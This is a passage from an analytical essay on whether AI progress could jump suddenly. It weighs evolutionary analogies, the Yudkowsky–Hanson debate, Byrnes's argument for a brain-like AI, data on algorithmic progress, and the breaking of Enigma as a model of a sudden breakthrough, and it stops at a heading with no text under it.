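Energy limits could also have kept a useful increase in brain size from evolving. Herculano-Houzel calculates that a billion neurons need about 6 kilocalories a day. Modern humans have about 60 billion more neurons than an ancestor with an orangutan-sized brain, so they need about 360 more kilocalories a day, probably more than great apes can spare on their diet. She thinks cooking may have removed this limit. AI developers, by contrast, have always been able to buy more hardware. AI Impacts argues that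 if extra hardware brought outsized gains, developers would already be using huge amounts of it by the time AI reached any given level. A jump would then require the opportunity for such gains to appear suddenly, for example through a new algorithm.

### What natural selection favoured

Christiano objected in 2018 that chimpanzees may be bad at science because being good at it never helped them. Richard Ngo quotes the objection at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. Natural selection doesn't favour skills for their usefulness many generations later, and it acts mainly on individuals, who barely benefit from passing on what they know. So it may never have favoured simple changes that would make chimpanzees much better at technology or at accumulating culture. Once such skills became advantageous in the human lineage, they could improve quickly. AI developers try to make their systems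 useful from the start, so Christiano expects the usefulness of AI to rise much more smoothly.

AI Impacts similarly argues that selection favoured getting by physically and socially in the short term, and that it is unclear whether humans outdid earlier hominids by an unusual margin on that standard. It also follows that someone selecting for human-like success could probably get a chimpanzee-sized brain that worked like a human one, only somewhat worse. The equivalent AI would be a mediocre worker that companies could still use.

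Yudkowsky answered in his 2021 exchange with Christiano that selection didn't favour science in humans either. It favoured skills such as chipping hand axes and outwitting other people, and the resulting brains were general enough for nuclear engineering. Christiano can explain why chimpanzees lack technical skills, but he also has to explain why humans acquired the capacity for so many at once.

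Ngo doubts that AI developers will be much better than evolution at spotting simple improvements. The field largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized them in their book *Perceptrons*. Developers also leave the detailed design of a model to the training process, and may train it on whatever is easiest to measure in the hope that other skills follow. Important abilities could then emerge as by-products, as they did in evolution.

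Ngo estimated a 50 percent chance that simple changes would make animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30 percent chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to AI. If Christiano's argument needs both claims, and they are independent, it has only a 15 percent chance of holding. But the second claim is very demanding because it covers "every" such change. Progress could be fairly smooth even if developers missed a few, especially since, as Ngo notes, people can compensate for whatever an AI system still does badly. Ngo called the numbers very rough and moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

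### Children and apes on the same tests

The argument seems to assume that one person is far more intelligent than one ape. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* by giving the same tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The physical tasks included keeping track of a hidden reward, comparing quantities and using a stick to reach something. In the social tasks, participants had to learn a trick by watching someone do it, follow somebody's gaze or work out what a person was trying to do.

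On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68 percent of trials right, and the orangutans about 59 percent. Chimpanzees were better than children at adding quantities and using the stick. On the social tasks, the children got about 74 percent right and the two ape species between 33 and 36 percent. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that small children have special skills for learning from other people, and that these skills later give them access to the rest of their culture's knowledge. They rejected the view that humans simply have more general intelligence.

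The tie in physical skills deserves caution because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children had most of their development ahead of them. Cantlon says in Nautilus that a one-year-old monkey does as well on a number task as a three-year-old child, because monkeys and apes mature much faster. The social comparison has its own problem, since a human ran every test and the children had been using language for about a year.

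Results from other species suggest that the tests don't distinguish well between levels of ability. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, found that macaques and baboons did about as well as apes, despite having far fewer cortical neurons. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar match in birds. *The lemur baseline* compares seven primate species, from mouse lemurs to chimpanzees, and finds no significant difference on the social tasks. If a mouse lemur can match a chimpanzee on the social tasks, a child's tie with a chimpanzee on the physical tasks doesn't prove much. The children's lead on the social tasks is more impressive, because the other primates all scored about the same on them.

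Cantlon and Piantadosi reject the idea of specialised human skills, arguing that differences in general information processing confound the evidence for it. The disagreement matters for AI because Cantlon and Piantadosi attribute the human advantage mainly to scale, while Herrmann and colleagues attribute it mostly to learning from others.

### Knowledge that accumulates

In Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that human brilliance comes from sharing information across communities and generations. Hanson has also argued that language and culture account for much of the human advantage. On this view, step three of the argument compares a chimpanzee with a person who has inherited knowledge built up over thousands of generations.

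Modern humans appeared about 300,000 years ago, and for nearly all of the time since, they lived by hunting and gathering, with brains already about as large as today's. If the brain alone had crossed a threshold that gave people power over the world, one would expect the effects to have shown up sooner.

Yudkowsky's best counterexample in the 2011 debate was Kanzi, a bonobo (a close relative of the chimpanzee) who grew up among researchers. As an infant, Kanzi picked up skills by watching the researchers try to teach them to his mother. Yudkowsky found this amazing, but pointed out that Kanzi didn't go on to become a leading scientist. Living with human culture isn't enough for an animal that can't absorb most of it. Yudkowsky also noted that four chimpanzees can't compete with one human, even though their brains together are about as large as one human brain.

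Kanzi's case shows that the individual brain matters, but not that the difference between individual brains is enormous. A small difference in the ability to copy others could be enough. Suppose a skill passes from one person to the next until somebody fails to copy it. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the average number of people who ever have the skill, counting its inventor, is:

1 ÷ (1 − p)

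This is the same formula as for neutrons in a pile below critical mass. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the skill's reach, from ten people to twenty. Ngo uses this to argue that culture may suddenly become much more useful as a species gets better at copying. So the cultural explanation still involves a threshold, but in the passing on of knowledge rather than in general intelligence.

In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023), Quintin Pope estimates how much passing on learned knowledge could matter. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. In most animals, nearly everything an individual learns is lost when it dies. If humans passed on just one part in ten thousand, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. The assumptions are crude, but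 even large errors in them would not change Pope's point that learning within a lifetime was already extremely fast and its results then started to accumulate.

### AI that starts with human culture

Pope argues that AI developers don't waste learning on that scale, because they put most of their computing power into training one large model, whereas evolution ran through billions of short lives and most of what was learned in each was lost. Since developers can't gain a factor of a billion by ending such waste, he sees no reason to expect a repeat of the human jump. He still thinks a fast takeoff is possible, either because AI speeds up AI research or because AI systems learn to gather their own training data in fields such as bioengineering. He expects both to be less abrupt than the start of human culture.

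Language models learn from human writing from the start. Yudkowsky and Soares accept in their online resource that language and science may therefore not be thresholds for AI as they might have been for people.

Human culture could be an overhang, a stock of knowledge and tools that an AI system already has access to and might suddenly become able to use. In one thought experiment, copies of a twelve-year-old get a thousand years to study the whole internet, and so do copies of a nineteen-year-old. The younger group might never produce anything new, while the older one might just be able to tell good ideas from bad, divide up the work and correct its own methods. If there is a sharp threshold somewhere between the two, an AI system that crossed it could get far more out of the same material.

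Such a system might also need much less time than people did. In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky imagined a mind running a million times faster than a human one, which would live through a year in about 31 seconds. He said the time since Socrates would pass in about eight hours, but the correct figure is about 21. At that speed, the 300,000-year history of *Homo sapiens* would take less than four months. Experiments wouldn't speed up by the same factor, so the speedup applies mainly to work that a mind can do by thinking and reading.

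AI progress so far looks more like rapid but gradual improvement than a sudden jump. For instance, the gains OpenAI's research agents made in 2026 were in kinds of work that earlier models could already sometimes do. This doesn't rule out a threshold later, but language models have drawn on nearly the same body of human writing for years, and each generation has used it better.

One of evolution's bottlenecks does have a counterpart in AI. A model may work out something useful during a task and lose it when the task ends, much as an animal's learning disappears at death. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AI might suddenly improve once developers fix its long-term memory and continuous learning. The gain could be large, because a company may run millions of copies of a model and could pool what they learn. It would still be far smaller than Pope's factor of a billion unless companies used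 vastly more computing power to run models than to train them. Developers can also already pass some of this learning to new models by training them on records of old ones at work.

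## The idea that one missing insight would be enough

Long-term memory is one candidate for what today's AI systems lack. A broader argument, which doesn't specify the missing piece, is that general intelligence has a fairly simple core that researchers have only partly found. If so, whoever finds the last part could turn a weak system into a very strong one with little further work.

Even a simple core of intelligence could be discovered gradually, with each piece making AI somewhat better. A sudden jump requires most of the value to come with the final piece. Yudkowsky compares this to dialling his telephone number, where getting 90 percent of the digits right still doesn't reach him.

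### The debate at Jane Street

Yudkowsky and Hanson debated this in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon control a larger fraction of their world than the first farmers or industrialists did of theirs. Yudkowsky defended the motion and imagined a small team that combines published research with some deep insights of its own, goes into a basement and builds an AI that can reprogram itself. He called this "a brain in a box in a basement".

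To guess how many insights were missing, he compared what an encyclopedia of cognitive science covers with what researchers already understood. He measured insights against Judea Pearl's mathematical treatment of cause and effect. He thought AI probably needed about ten more of that size, definitely more than one and probably fewer than a hundred. He admitted this was mostly intuition. He pointed out that human DNA holds only about 750 megabytes, most of it probably junk, and has to describe the whole body. So he doubted that the brain relies on a thousand deep principles.

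Hanson thought that a mind's power comes mostly from its content, the huge number of facts, routines and strategies in it. He compared a mind to New York. He predicted that if somebody built a new city in the desert with better-placed roads and subways, few people would come, because a city is good mainly because of the many people doing many specific things in it. He thought a well-designed AI that knew hardly anything would have the same trouble competing with the rest of the world. Yudkowsky replied that such an AI could very quickly take most of the content it needed from the internet.

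Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about Eurisko, an early program by Douglas Lenat that could modify itself. It had an elegant design, but its growth soon stalled. Lenat concluded that it had too little knowledge and went on to build Cyc, a system with far more. Hanson agreed with Lenat's diagnosis. Yudkowsky answered that Cyc had all that knowledge and hadn't taken off either.

Before the debate, 45 audience members sided with Yudkowsky and 40 with Hanson. Afterwards, 32 sided with Yudkowsky and 33 with Hanson. In *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, Hanson (2011) claimed a win, though he put the claim in quotation marks, but the main change was that 20 fewer people took a side.

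Language models have since partly supported both Yudkowsky's view and Hanson's. The method for training one is short and general, as Yudkowsky expected, and the model picks up knowledge without people having to enter it. But a model is useless until it has absorbed an enormous amount of human writing, which is content in Hanson's sense.

### AlphaGo Zero

According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an example of a big, lumpy innovation that greatly improves a system could change Hanson's mind. Yudkowsky thought one such example was AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that Google's AI company DeepMind presented in 2017.

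Earlier versions of AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network and learned by playing against itself, without any human games. It reached a superhuman level in three days and became the strongest version yet. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) stressed that the program got better when its makers discarded centuries of accumulated human knowledge of Go. He also noted that Go programs had gone from never seriously threatening a professional to playing far better than any human in about two years, without any self-improvement.

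Hanson replied that computer scientists regularly find simple tools that work on many problems. Methods for sorting lists and linear regression, the standard way to fit a line to data, are also superhuman. AlphaGo Zero added one more such tool. But software that does many different things well usually combines these tools in very complicated ways, and Hanson saw no reason to think this tool was the last one needed, or close to it. He accepted that both views were hard to disprove.

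I think Hanson has the better of this exchange, at least as far as Go is concerned.

Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so a computer can generate as much practice as it needs. That is impossible for most of what people do. Yudkowsky granted that Go is a closed system, but people had the same rules and still took centuries to learn what the program learned in days.

### A new kind of AI from a small team

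Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, gives the fullest recent version of the argument in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He holds that language models lack the simple core and will never acquire it, whatever developers add to them. For example, he says they will never found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help.

Byrnes's evidence that a better method exists is the human cortex. It consists of about a hundred million similar units, each with roughly six layers, and he regards it as more or less one learning algorithm that starts from a random state. Humans invented farming, computers and rockets without any change to this design. Nobody knows how it works, so researchers have yet to discover at least one powerful learning algorithm.

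Byrnes expects the new kind of AI to need very little computing power, perhaps a single gaming chip to match a person. He also expects that getting from a system that seems irrelevant to a superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of research. The scenario *AI 2027* has millions of person-years of research in the same gap. He thinks the gap would last two years at most, and that a single training run might even cross all of it.

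This is because the two kinds of AI learn differently. A language model imitates human text, which makes it useful early but helps it less in going beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself. Nobody would pay it much attention until it did valuable work that language models couldn't, and by then its makers would have solved nearly all the hard problems. The remaining progress would come from more training, more artificial neurons, higher speed and large numbers of copies.

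This takeoff doesn't need self-improvement. Byrnes uses a rough formula from Bostrom:

rate of improvement = effort put into improving AI ÷ difficulty of improving it

In an intelligence explosion, improving AI may be hard, but research effort grows fast enough to make up for it. Byrnes instead expects progress to be easy once somebody has the right method, so ordinary effort would be enough. AI that does excellent AI research would speed up the process further, but only after the disputed part was over.

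One objection is that with so much money at stake, somebody would have found such a method already. Byrnes concedes that very profitable breakthroughs rarely go undiscovered for years, but gives wheeled suitcases as an exception. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that was still unsolved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. This second example shows that a large reward doesn't guarantee a quick discovery, but it doesn't show that the discovery will be simple.

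### Hardware and skills in waiting

A late discovery could have large effects at once because of an overhang. The simplest kind is a hardware overhang. Suppose a company has just enough chips to run one very large model, and somebody finds a method that does the same work with a hundredth of the computing power. The company could then run a hundred copies on the same chips, or try a far larger model.

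Byrnes's numbers imply a much bigger overhang. He expects human-level AI to need a thousandth of the training compute of language models in 2022, and training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations. A company able to use 10^26 operations could train 5,000 of the new systems, or use all that compute to train one. The 5,000 systems would multiply the company's output by 5,000 only on work that divides neatly among them.

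Hanson accepted that an overhang could cause a shock in one case, the emulation of a human brain by scanning it and running a computer model of it. Even an almost-correct model would be useless, but a correct one would work as well as the person. If chips were already cheap when the last technical problem was solved, the first successful team could run a great many emulations. Hanson thought it more likely that computing would still be expensive then.

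Skills can form an overhang too. Language models already know far more than any one person and work much faster. If all they lack is, say, the ability to keep learning from their own work, the first system with that ability would have this knowledge and speed from the start, and might be formidable even if it learned clumsily.

But this requires a missing piece that can be added to existing models, and developers could then also add a crude early version. They would probably see a modest improvement first and a larger one later. Byrnes's system avoids this problem because it isn't built on language models, but that also means it has to learn everything itself instead of starting with their skills.

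### Where past gains came from

The history of language models gives some evidence of how much a single insight can do. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that better algorithms had cut the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about 20,000-fold in nine years. They estimated that the largest single innovation, the transformer, gave a sevenfold saving, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. The transformer is the network design from 2017 that nearly all language models now use.

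In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments to find the sources of these gains. They trained small models, changed one component at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, the tested changes made models 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, the older design that the transformer replaced. Adding published estimates for better data and other changes brought the total to about 76 times, far below 20,000.

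Most of the difference may come from gains that grow with scale. The transformer's error falls faster with compute than the LSTM's, because its scaling law has a higher exponent. Suppose an old method has an exponent of 0.05, a new one has 0.06, and they perform equally well at some small amount of compute. When the new method uses a million times that amount, the old one needs about 16 times as much compute as the new one to match it. At a trillion times the original amount, the old one needs about 250 times as much, even if nobody has improved the new method in the meantime.

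Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues find a total gain of 3,360-fold:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the LSTM with the transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes they include | 2.6 | 12% |

The largest transformer they trained had only 29 million parameters, so the figure of 352 is extrapolated far beyond their experiments. They also leave out improvements in data and newer reasoning methods. Still, if they are even roughly right, progress in training algorithms was much lumpier than Hanson's picture of many small gains suggests.

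Whether the transformer counts as a jump depends on which trend it is compared with. Gundlach and colleagues put its advantage at about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels. The compute behind notable models was growing about 4.1-fold a year, so the transformer was worth roughly three years of that growth, or decades of small algorithmic changes alone. Its advantage then rose gradually to 352-fold as companies paid for larger training runs.

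Gains that depend on scale are hard to discover with little computing power. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an important idea may look modest in small experiments, or even make small models worse, so a researcher with only a few chips could discard it. A large company might be surprised by the gain, but only after trying the idea at full scale.

Small improvements matter more when we look beyond training compute. Skarupke (2026), in *How LLMs Keep on Getting Better*, notes that current open models still broadly resemble the 2017 transformer, but almost every detail has changed. Better data also accounts for much of the progress, which is why Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer.

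*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) reports that training a model as good as GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 seven years later, a 600-fold drop. Byrnes roughly attributes a factor of six to cheaper hardware, five to better learning algorithms, 2.5 to tuning the software to the machines and eight to better data.

Byrnes takes this as weak support for a sudden takeoff. If learning algorithms have improved only about tenfold since the transformer, then researchers get close to the limit of a new method fairly quickly, and they might do the same with the next one. One reader of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* objected that he leaves out too much, including the training of models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. This training came years after the transformer and made advanced mathematics and programming possible. A small model trained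 this way can match a larger one that wasn't, which would count as a big efficiency gain.

### Whether a new method would start out weak

In a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that a new kind of AI would first appear in a weak and inefficient form. Developers could combine it with language models, so its gains would blend into existing trends, and they could use more hardware to make up for its inefficiency. Greenblatt expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, somebody will use a huge cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research. Plentiful hardware would then make the change more gradual by letting bad early versions do useful work.

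Greenblatt also doubts that a simple core means quick development. He thinks a 30-page guide could convey the core of modern language models, yet getting from that core to current systems took many years of research.

Byrnes replies that weak versions may well exist, but language models will outperform them at everything they can do. He starts counting his 30 person-years only when the new systems do something impressive that language models can't. He is also sceptical about combining the two kinds of system. A language model learns to repeat a puzzling remark instead of asking what it means, as a person would, and Byrnes thinks this built-in tendency to repeat would get in the way of understanding.

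Another reader argued that evolution keeps a change only if it helps straight away. If the brain's algorithm contains 20 innovations, each was probably useful when it appeared, so an AI with half of them should be useful too. A third reader replied that inventors developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines that all worked, but someone who copies a finished engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. So the order in which researchers discover the parts, which nobody knows, matters.

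Byrnes's best challenge to the gradual view is to ask what obstacle would let a system do impressive work but keep it well short of superintelligence for years. Greenblatt suggests inefficiency, since the first systems to match top experts might need a thousand times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, as Epoch AI has estimated, closing that gap would take nearly seven years. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a central forecast of about a 20-fold reduction a year, with a range from 2 to 200. At the central rate, the gap would close in a little over two years, which is about the longest takeoff that Byrnes expects.

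Go gives some idea of how much more compute it takes to surpass human level. Greenblatt estimates that a program needs 30 to 300 times more compute to get from a skilled amateur's level to far beyond the best player. With compute growing 4.1-fold a year, that increase would take two and a half to four years. With a 5,000-fold compute overhang, developers could make the jump at once. So the dispute is largely about whether the new method is already efficient when people first notice it.

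### What the advances of 2026 change

Yudkowsky's estimate has fallen since the debate. In a later TED talk, he guessed that superintelligence would take zero to two more breakthroughs the size of the transformer.

Developments in 2026 make it more plausible that no insight is missing. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability, and attributes it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These are language models with extra training, so the existing approach had room for a large improvement without a change to its core. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change improved performance as much as using about ten times more training compute, an increase that takes roughly a year and a half at the usual rate of growth. The insight was substantial, but it fell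 far short of turning a weak system into a superhuman one.

Byrnes wrote in 2025 that language models would remain research tools in the same class as search engines and programming software. That already looks wrong, because OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks people give them. His test of running a large business alone is harder. The agents' weak judgement and limited learning on the job are faults one would expect if an insight were missing, though more training has often reduced faults of this kind.

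If a piece is missing after all, stronger language models have mixed effects on the size of the jump. They narrow the gap between existing AI and a system that can do everything people can, but they also give the missing piece more skills to build on and can help look for it. Byrnes says he isn't sure he would even care if language models found the new method, since his concern is what happens afterwards. But it would matter for his forecast, because he expects a small group with few resources to build superintelligence in a world much like that of 2025. If language models make the discovery, it will probably happen inside a company that runs huge numbers of them, in a world that they have already changed a good deal.

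## The breaking of Enigma as a model of a sudden breakthrough

During the Second World War, codebreakers at Bletchley Park read German Enigma messages that the German forces believed were secure. This looks like a real case of progress waiting on a missing insight, because a problem that had seemed hopeless became routine, and the people who solved it kept their success secret. Whether it works as a model for AI depends on how the codebreakers broke the cipher and how long it took them.

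### The machine and its settings

An Enigma machine looked like a typewriter with a panel of lamps, one for each letter. When the operator pressed a key, current passed through a plugboard on the front and then through three rotors, wired discs that scrambled the letters. A reflector sent the current back through the rotors by a different route and out through the plugboard to a lamp, which showed the coded letter. The right-hand rotor moved one step with every key press, so the scrambling kept changing. To read a message, the recipient set up another machine with the same settings and typed in the coded text.

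By the start of the war the Allies knew how the army's rotors were wired, but they still had to find each day's settings. There are 60 ways to choose three rotors from five and put them in order, and 26 × 26 × 26 = 17,576 starting positions for the three. That makes about 1.05 million rotor settings.

The plugboard added far more. Ten cables each swapped a pair of letters, which left six letters unchanged. As Codes and Ciphers' *Counting the Possible Plugboard Settings* explains, the first cable can join any of 325 pairs, the second any of the 276 pairs that remain, and so on down to 28 for the tenth. Multiplying these numbers together counts every arrangement once for each order in which an operator could plug in the cables, so the last step is to divide by the 3,628,800 possible orders:

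(325 × 276 × … × 28) ÷ 3,628,800 = 150,738,274,937,250

Each rotor setting could be combined with about 1.5 × 10^14 plugboard settings, which gave about 1.6 × 10^20 settings in all. In *The Cryptographic Mathematics of Enigma*, Miller (2019) gets about 10^23 by including the rings that control when one rotor turns the next.

A machine that tried a million settings a second would take about five million years to try 1.6 × 10^20 of them. A machine a thousand times faster would still take five thousand years. Even a huge improvement in plain trial and error would therefore not have let the Allies read any Enigma messages.

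### Getting round the plugboard

Codebreakers broke Enigma messages using a crib, a stretch of ordinary text that they guessed was somewhere in the message. The economist Oehlen writes in *Enigma* (2025) that certain weather reports always began VONVONWEWABOULOGNE, "from weather station Boulogne". The Royal Air Force sometimes laid mines in chosen places so that the Germans would report them in predictable words.

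Because of the reflector, Enigma never turned a letter into itself. This helped codebreakers to find where a crib belonged. They slid it along the coded text and rejected any position where a letter of the crib stood opposite the same letter in the code. In a wrong position, each letter has about a 1 in 26 chance of such a clash, so a 20-letter crib escapes all of them with probability:

(25/26)^20 ≈ 0.46

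The rule therefore eliminated about 54 percent of the wrong positions before anyone tried any settings. A 20-letter crib fits into a 100-letter message in 81 places, and on average the rule would leave about 37 of the 80 wrong ones. Codebreakers preferred phrases that usually came at the beginning or end of a message, since these left fewer places to try.

The next step was to test the rotor settings without knowing the plugboard. Turing used this example, which begins with the German for "no additions":

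| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coded text | D | A | E | D | A | Q | O | Z | S | I |
| Crib | K | E | I | N | E | Z | U | S | A | E |

A and E stand opposite each other at positions 2 and 5. Suppose the codebreaker picks a rotor setting to test and guesses that a cable joins A to a letter X. At position 2, the rotors turn X into another letter, which must be joined to E. At position 5, three steps later, the rotors must also turn X into the letter joined to E. The cables don't change during a message, so the two letters must be the same. If they differ, the guess of X is wrong. If all 26 guesses for A fail (including the guess that A has no cable), the rotor setting is wrong.

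The two positions form a loop, from A to E and back. At a wrong rotor setting, each guess has about a 1 in 26 chance of passing one loop by luck, so one of the 26 guesses typically survives. Each further independent loop reduces the number of false survivors by another factor of 26. A given rotor order has 17,576 positions with 26 guesses at each, or 26^4 cases, so a crib with four loops leaves about one false survivor.

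With this method, the codebreakers had to try only 26 plugboard partners for one letter at each rotor setting, instead of 1.5 × 10^14 plugboards. Over all 60 rotor orders, that comes to about 27 million cases, nearly six trillion times fewer than before.

The bombe, which Turing designed in 1939, did this work with electric circuits. It contained copies of Enigma's rotors, which operators connected to match the loops in the crib. Durand-Richard and Guillot, in *From Poznań to Bletchley Park*, say that the bombe took about 20 minutes to go through the 17,576 positions and could often test three rotor orders at once. At that rate, all 60 orders would take six hours and 40 minutes, plus the time to set up each run. The machine stopped whenever it found no contradiction, and people then checked the result and worked out the remaining cables.

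Turing's original design needed a crib with several loops. Gordon Welchman, another mathematician at Bletchley Park, reduced this need with the diagonal board, a panel of wiring based on the fact that a cable joining A to Z also joins Z to A. In the example, suppose the guess is that A's partner is Z. Position 9 then gives a partner for S, and position 8 uses that to give a partner for Z. Because the board has already set A as Z's partner, any other answer is a contradiction, which would not appear without the board because the crib has no loop there.

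*Bletchley Park and the Bombe* estimates that the diagonal board doubled the number of deductions from each guess. Codebreakers could then use shorter cribs with fewer loops, or even no loops. The first bombe arrived in March 1940 without a diagonal board, and the first one with a board followed that August.

### The comparison with AI

Enigma is most convincing as a model of a sudden breakthrough when viewed from 1931. That year, French intelligence bought Enigma manuals from an employee of the German cipher service. France's cipher experts called Enigma "a machine against which we can do nothing, even with your documents". The British also saw the papers and declined to share the cost.

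Measured by the number of messages read, progress on Enigma was zero for years, and even a thousandfold better search would not have changed that. Then one idea made the search trillions of times smaller. The small team that had the idea kept it secret, reading messages became routine, and Germany kept using the machine until it lost the war. The equivalent in AI would be a project whose systems stay nearly useless until someone finds a way around the main obstacle, without its rivals noticing. This analogy assumes that building intelligence is something like finding a key, which is a separate question.

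The defence writer Laird (2026), in *From Bletchley Park to the AI Age*, compares the breaking of Enigma with AI but draws almost the opposite lesson, which he calls "co-evolution, not revolution". He thinks the Allies' advantage came from combining machines, people and procedures, and that each side kept adapting to the other for years. He expects rivals to respond to AI in the same way, by attacking its data and exploiting its weaknesses. But this argument is about competition between states, and an ability could still appear suddenly and meet countermeasures later.

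I. J. Good joined Bletchley Park in 1941 and later forecast that mechanical brains would become useful only near a critical size. The fact that he worked there doesn't show that the idea came from codebreaking.

### What the Poles already knew

Polish codebreakers had been reading Enigma messages for years before the British did, a history that the picture of a sudden British breakthrough omits. Poland's cipher bureau had made no progress with the machine since the German navy adopted it in 1926. In 1929 it ran a cryptography course for mathematics students in Poznań, and it later recruited three of them. One of them, Marian Rejewski, began working out the wiring of the military rotors in 1932, using the mathematics of permutations, or rearrangements, and the documents that the French had bought. By January 1933 the Poles had plans for a working copy of the machine.

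This is probably the closest thing to a real jump in the story. But measured by the share of Enigma messages that anyone outside Germany could read, it is one of the first cases that AI Impacts sets aside. It also depended on years of preparation and on stolen papers from a German informant. At first, the Poles also needed daily settings from the same informant to read messages regularly.

Finding the settings without his help took longer. For three years the Poles relied on slow hand methods that often gave only part of the answer. In 1936 they found a way round the plugboard by exploiting a German procedure. At the start of each message, the operator typed a three-letter setting twice, so the first and fourth coded letters always stood for the same letter. By comparing many messages, the Poles could link first letters to fourth letters in closed chains. The plugboard changed the letters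 in the chains but not the chains' lengths, which therefore depended only on the rotors.

Only three rotors were in use at the time, so there were six possible orders and 105,456 settings. The Poles built a machine to find the chain lengths for each setting and put the results in a catalogue, which let them find a day's rotor setting in minutes. They had taken the plugboard out of the search several years before the first bombe.

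The British also had part of the answer. By 1937 Dilly Knox, their leading Enigma expert, could break versions that had no plugboard. On the military machine, he got stuck on the wiring between the keyboard and the first rotor, which he assumed was random. In July 1939, at a meeting near Warsaw, the Poles told him that it connected A to A, B to B and so on. One of his assistants had suggested this earlier, but Knox had thought it too simple.

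Knox's breakthrough resembles Yudkowsky's example of the telephone number, in which the last digit is worth more than all the others. Knox had methods that he couldn't use on the military machine until he learned a single fact. But that fact helped him so much because he had already done most of the work.

### Methods lost and regained

The Germans kept changing the machine or the way they used it, and the codebreakers repeatedly lost what they had gained. Durand-Richard and Guillot describe most of these changes, and Oehlen covers the last one.

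| German change | What the codebreakers lost | How they recovered |
|---|---|---|
| November 1937: new reflector | The Polish catalogue | The Poles made a new one within weeks |
| September 1938: new procedure for message settings | The second catalogue | Perforated sheets and a machine, the bomba, by November |
| December 1938: two more rotors | Quick solutions, since there were now ten times as many rotor orders | The British finished a much larger set of sheets in January 1940 |
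| May 1940: operators stop typing the setting twice | The sheets and the bomba | Operators' mistakes at first, then the bombe |
| February 1942: fourth rotor on U-boat machines | U-boat messages | Regular reading again from December 1942 |

The bomba used several sets of Enigma rotors to search for settings that would explain patterns in the repeated letters. At first it found the daily settings in less than two hours. After the Germans introduced two more rotors, searches could take 17 hours. The Poles would have needed 60 bombas to keep up the earlier speed, which they couldn't afford. Crypto Museum explains that the change of May 1940 made the bomba useless because it removed the repetition the machine relied on. Knox and Turing preferred to work from cribs because they had expected something like this.

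Bletchley Park's loss of access to U-boat messages in 1942 is harder to reconcile with the view that one decisive idea broke Enigma. The fourth rotor multiplied the number of starting positions by 26, to 456,976. At the old speed, a bombe would have needed almost nine hours for each rotor order instead of 20 minutes. Bletchley Park still had Turing's method and Welchman's improvement, but for about ten months could not read the messages that mattered most to Atlantic shipping.

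These setbacks are weaker evidence against a jump in AI than they might seem, because nobody changes the laws of learning to stop researchers from discovering them. An insight into intelligence should therefore remain valid once found. But the U-boat case shows that a correct insight can be of little use when the remaining work needs more computing power than the available machines have.

### From a small team to a factory

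In late 1939 the research group at Bletchley Park was small enough to work in a converted stable. By 1945 the site had about 10,000 staff. Welchman considered his plan for organising the work, rather than the diagonal board, his biggest contribution to the war. Separate teams recorded incoming traffic, looked for cribs, ran the machines and decoded the messages, and staff compiled card indexes of German units, officers and technical terms.

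The number of bombes grew slowly, from five in June 1941 to 15 that November, 49 in January 1943 and about 200 by the end of the war. In all of 1940, codebreakers read 178 messages with the first two bombes. Using all methods combined, Bletchley Park was reading about 39,000 messages a month by 1942 and 84,000 a month by the end of 1943. Carter, in *The Turing Bombe*, puts the peak at about 4,000 a day and compares the process to an industrial production line.

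Reading naval messages also required documents that codebreakers could not deduce. The German navy disguised its message settings with printed tables. Durand-Richard and Guillot say that Turing worked out the system soon after he arrived but could do little without the tables. The British got them by capturing German vessels.

Bletchley Park cost little by the standards of the war. Oehlen cites an estimate of at least £12 million, or about $50 million at the time, compared with $2 billion for the atomic bomb project. A small team had the central ideas, but reading messages in bulk took a large organisation and state support.

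### How much Ultra mattered

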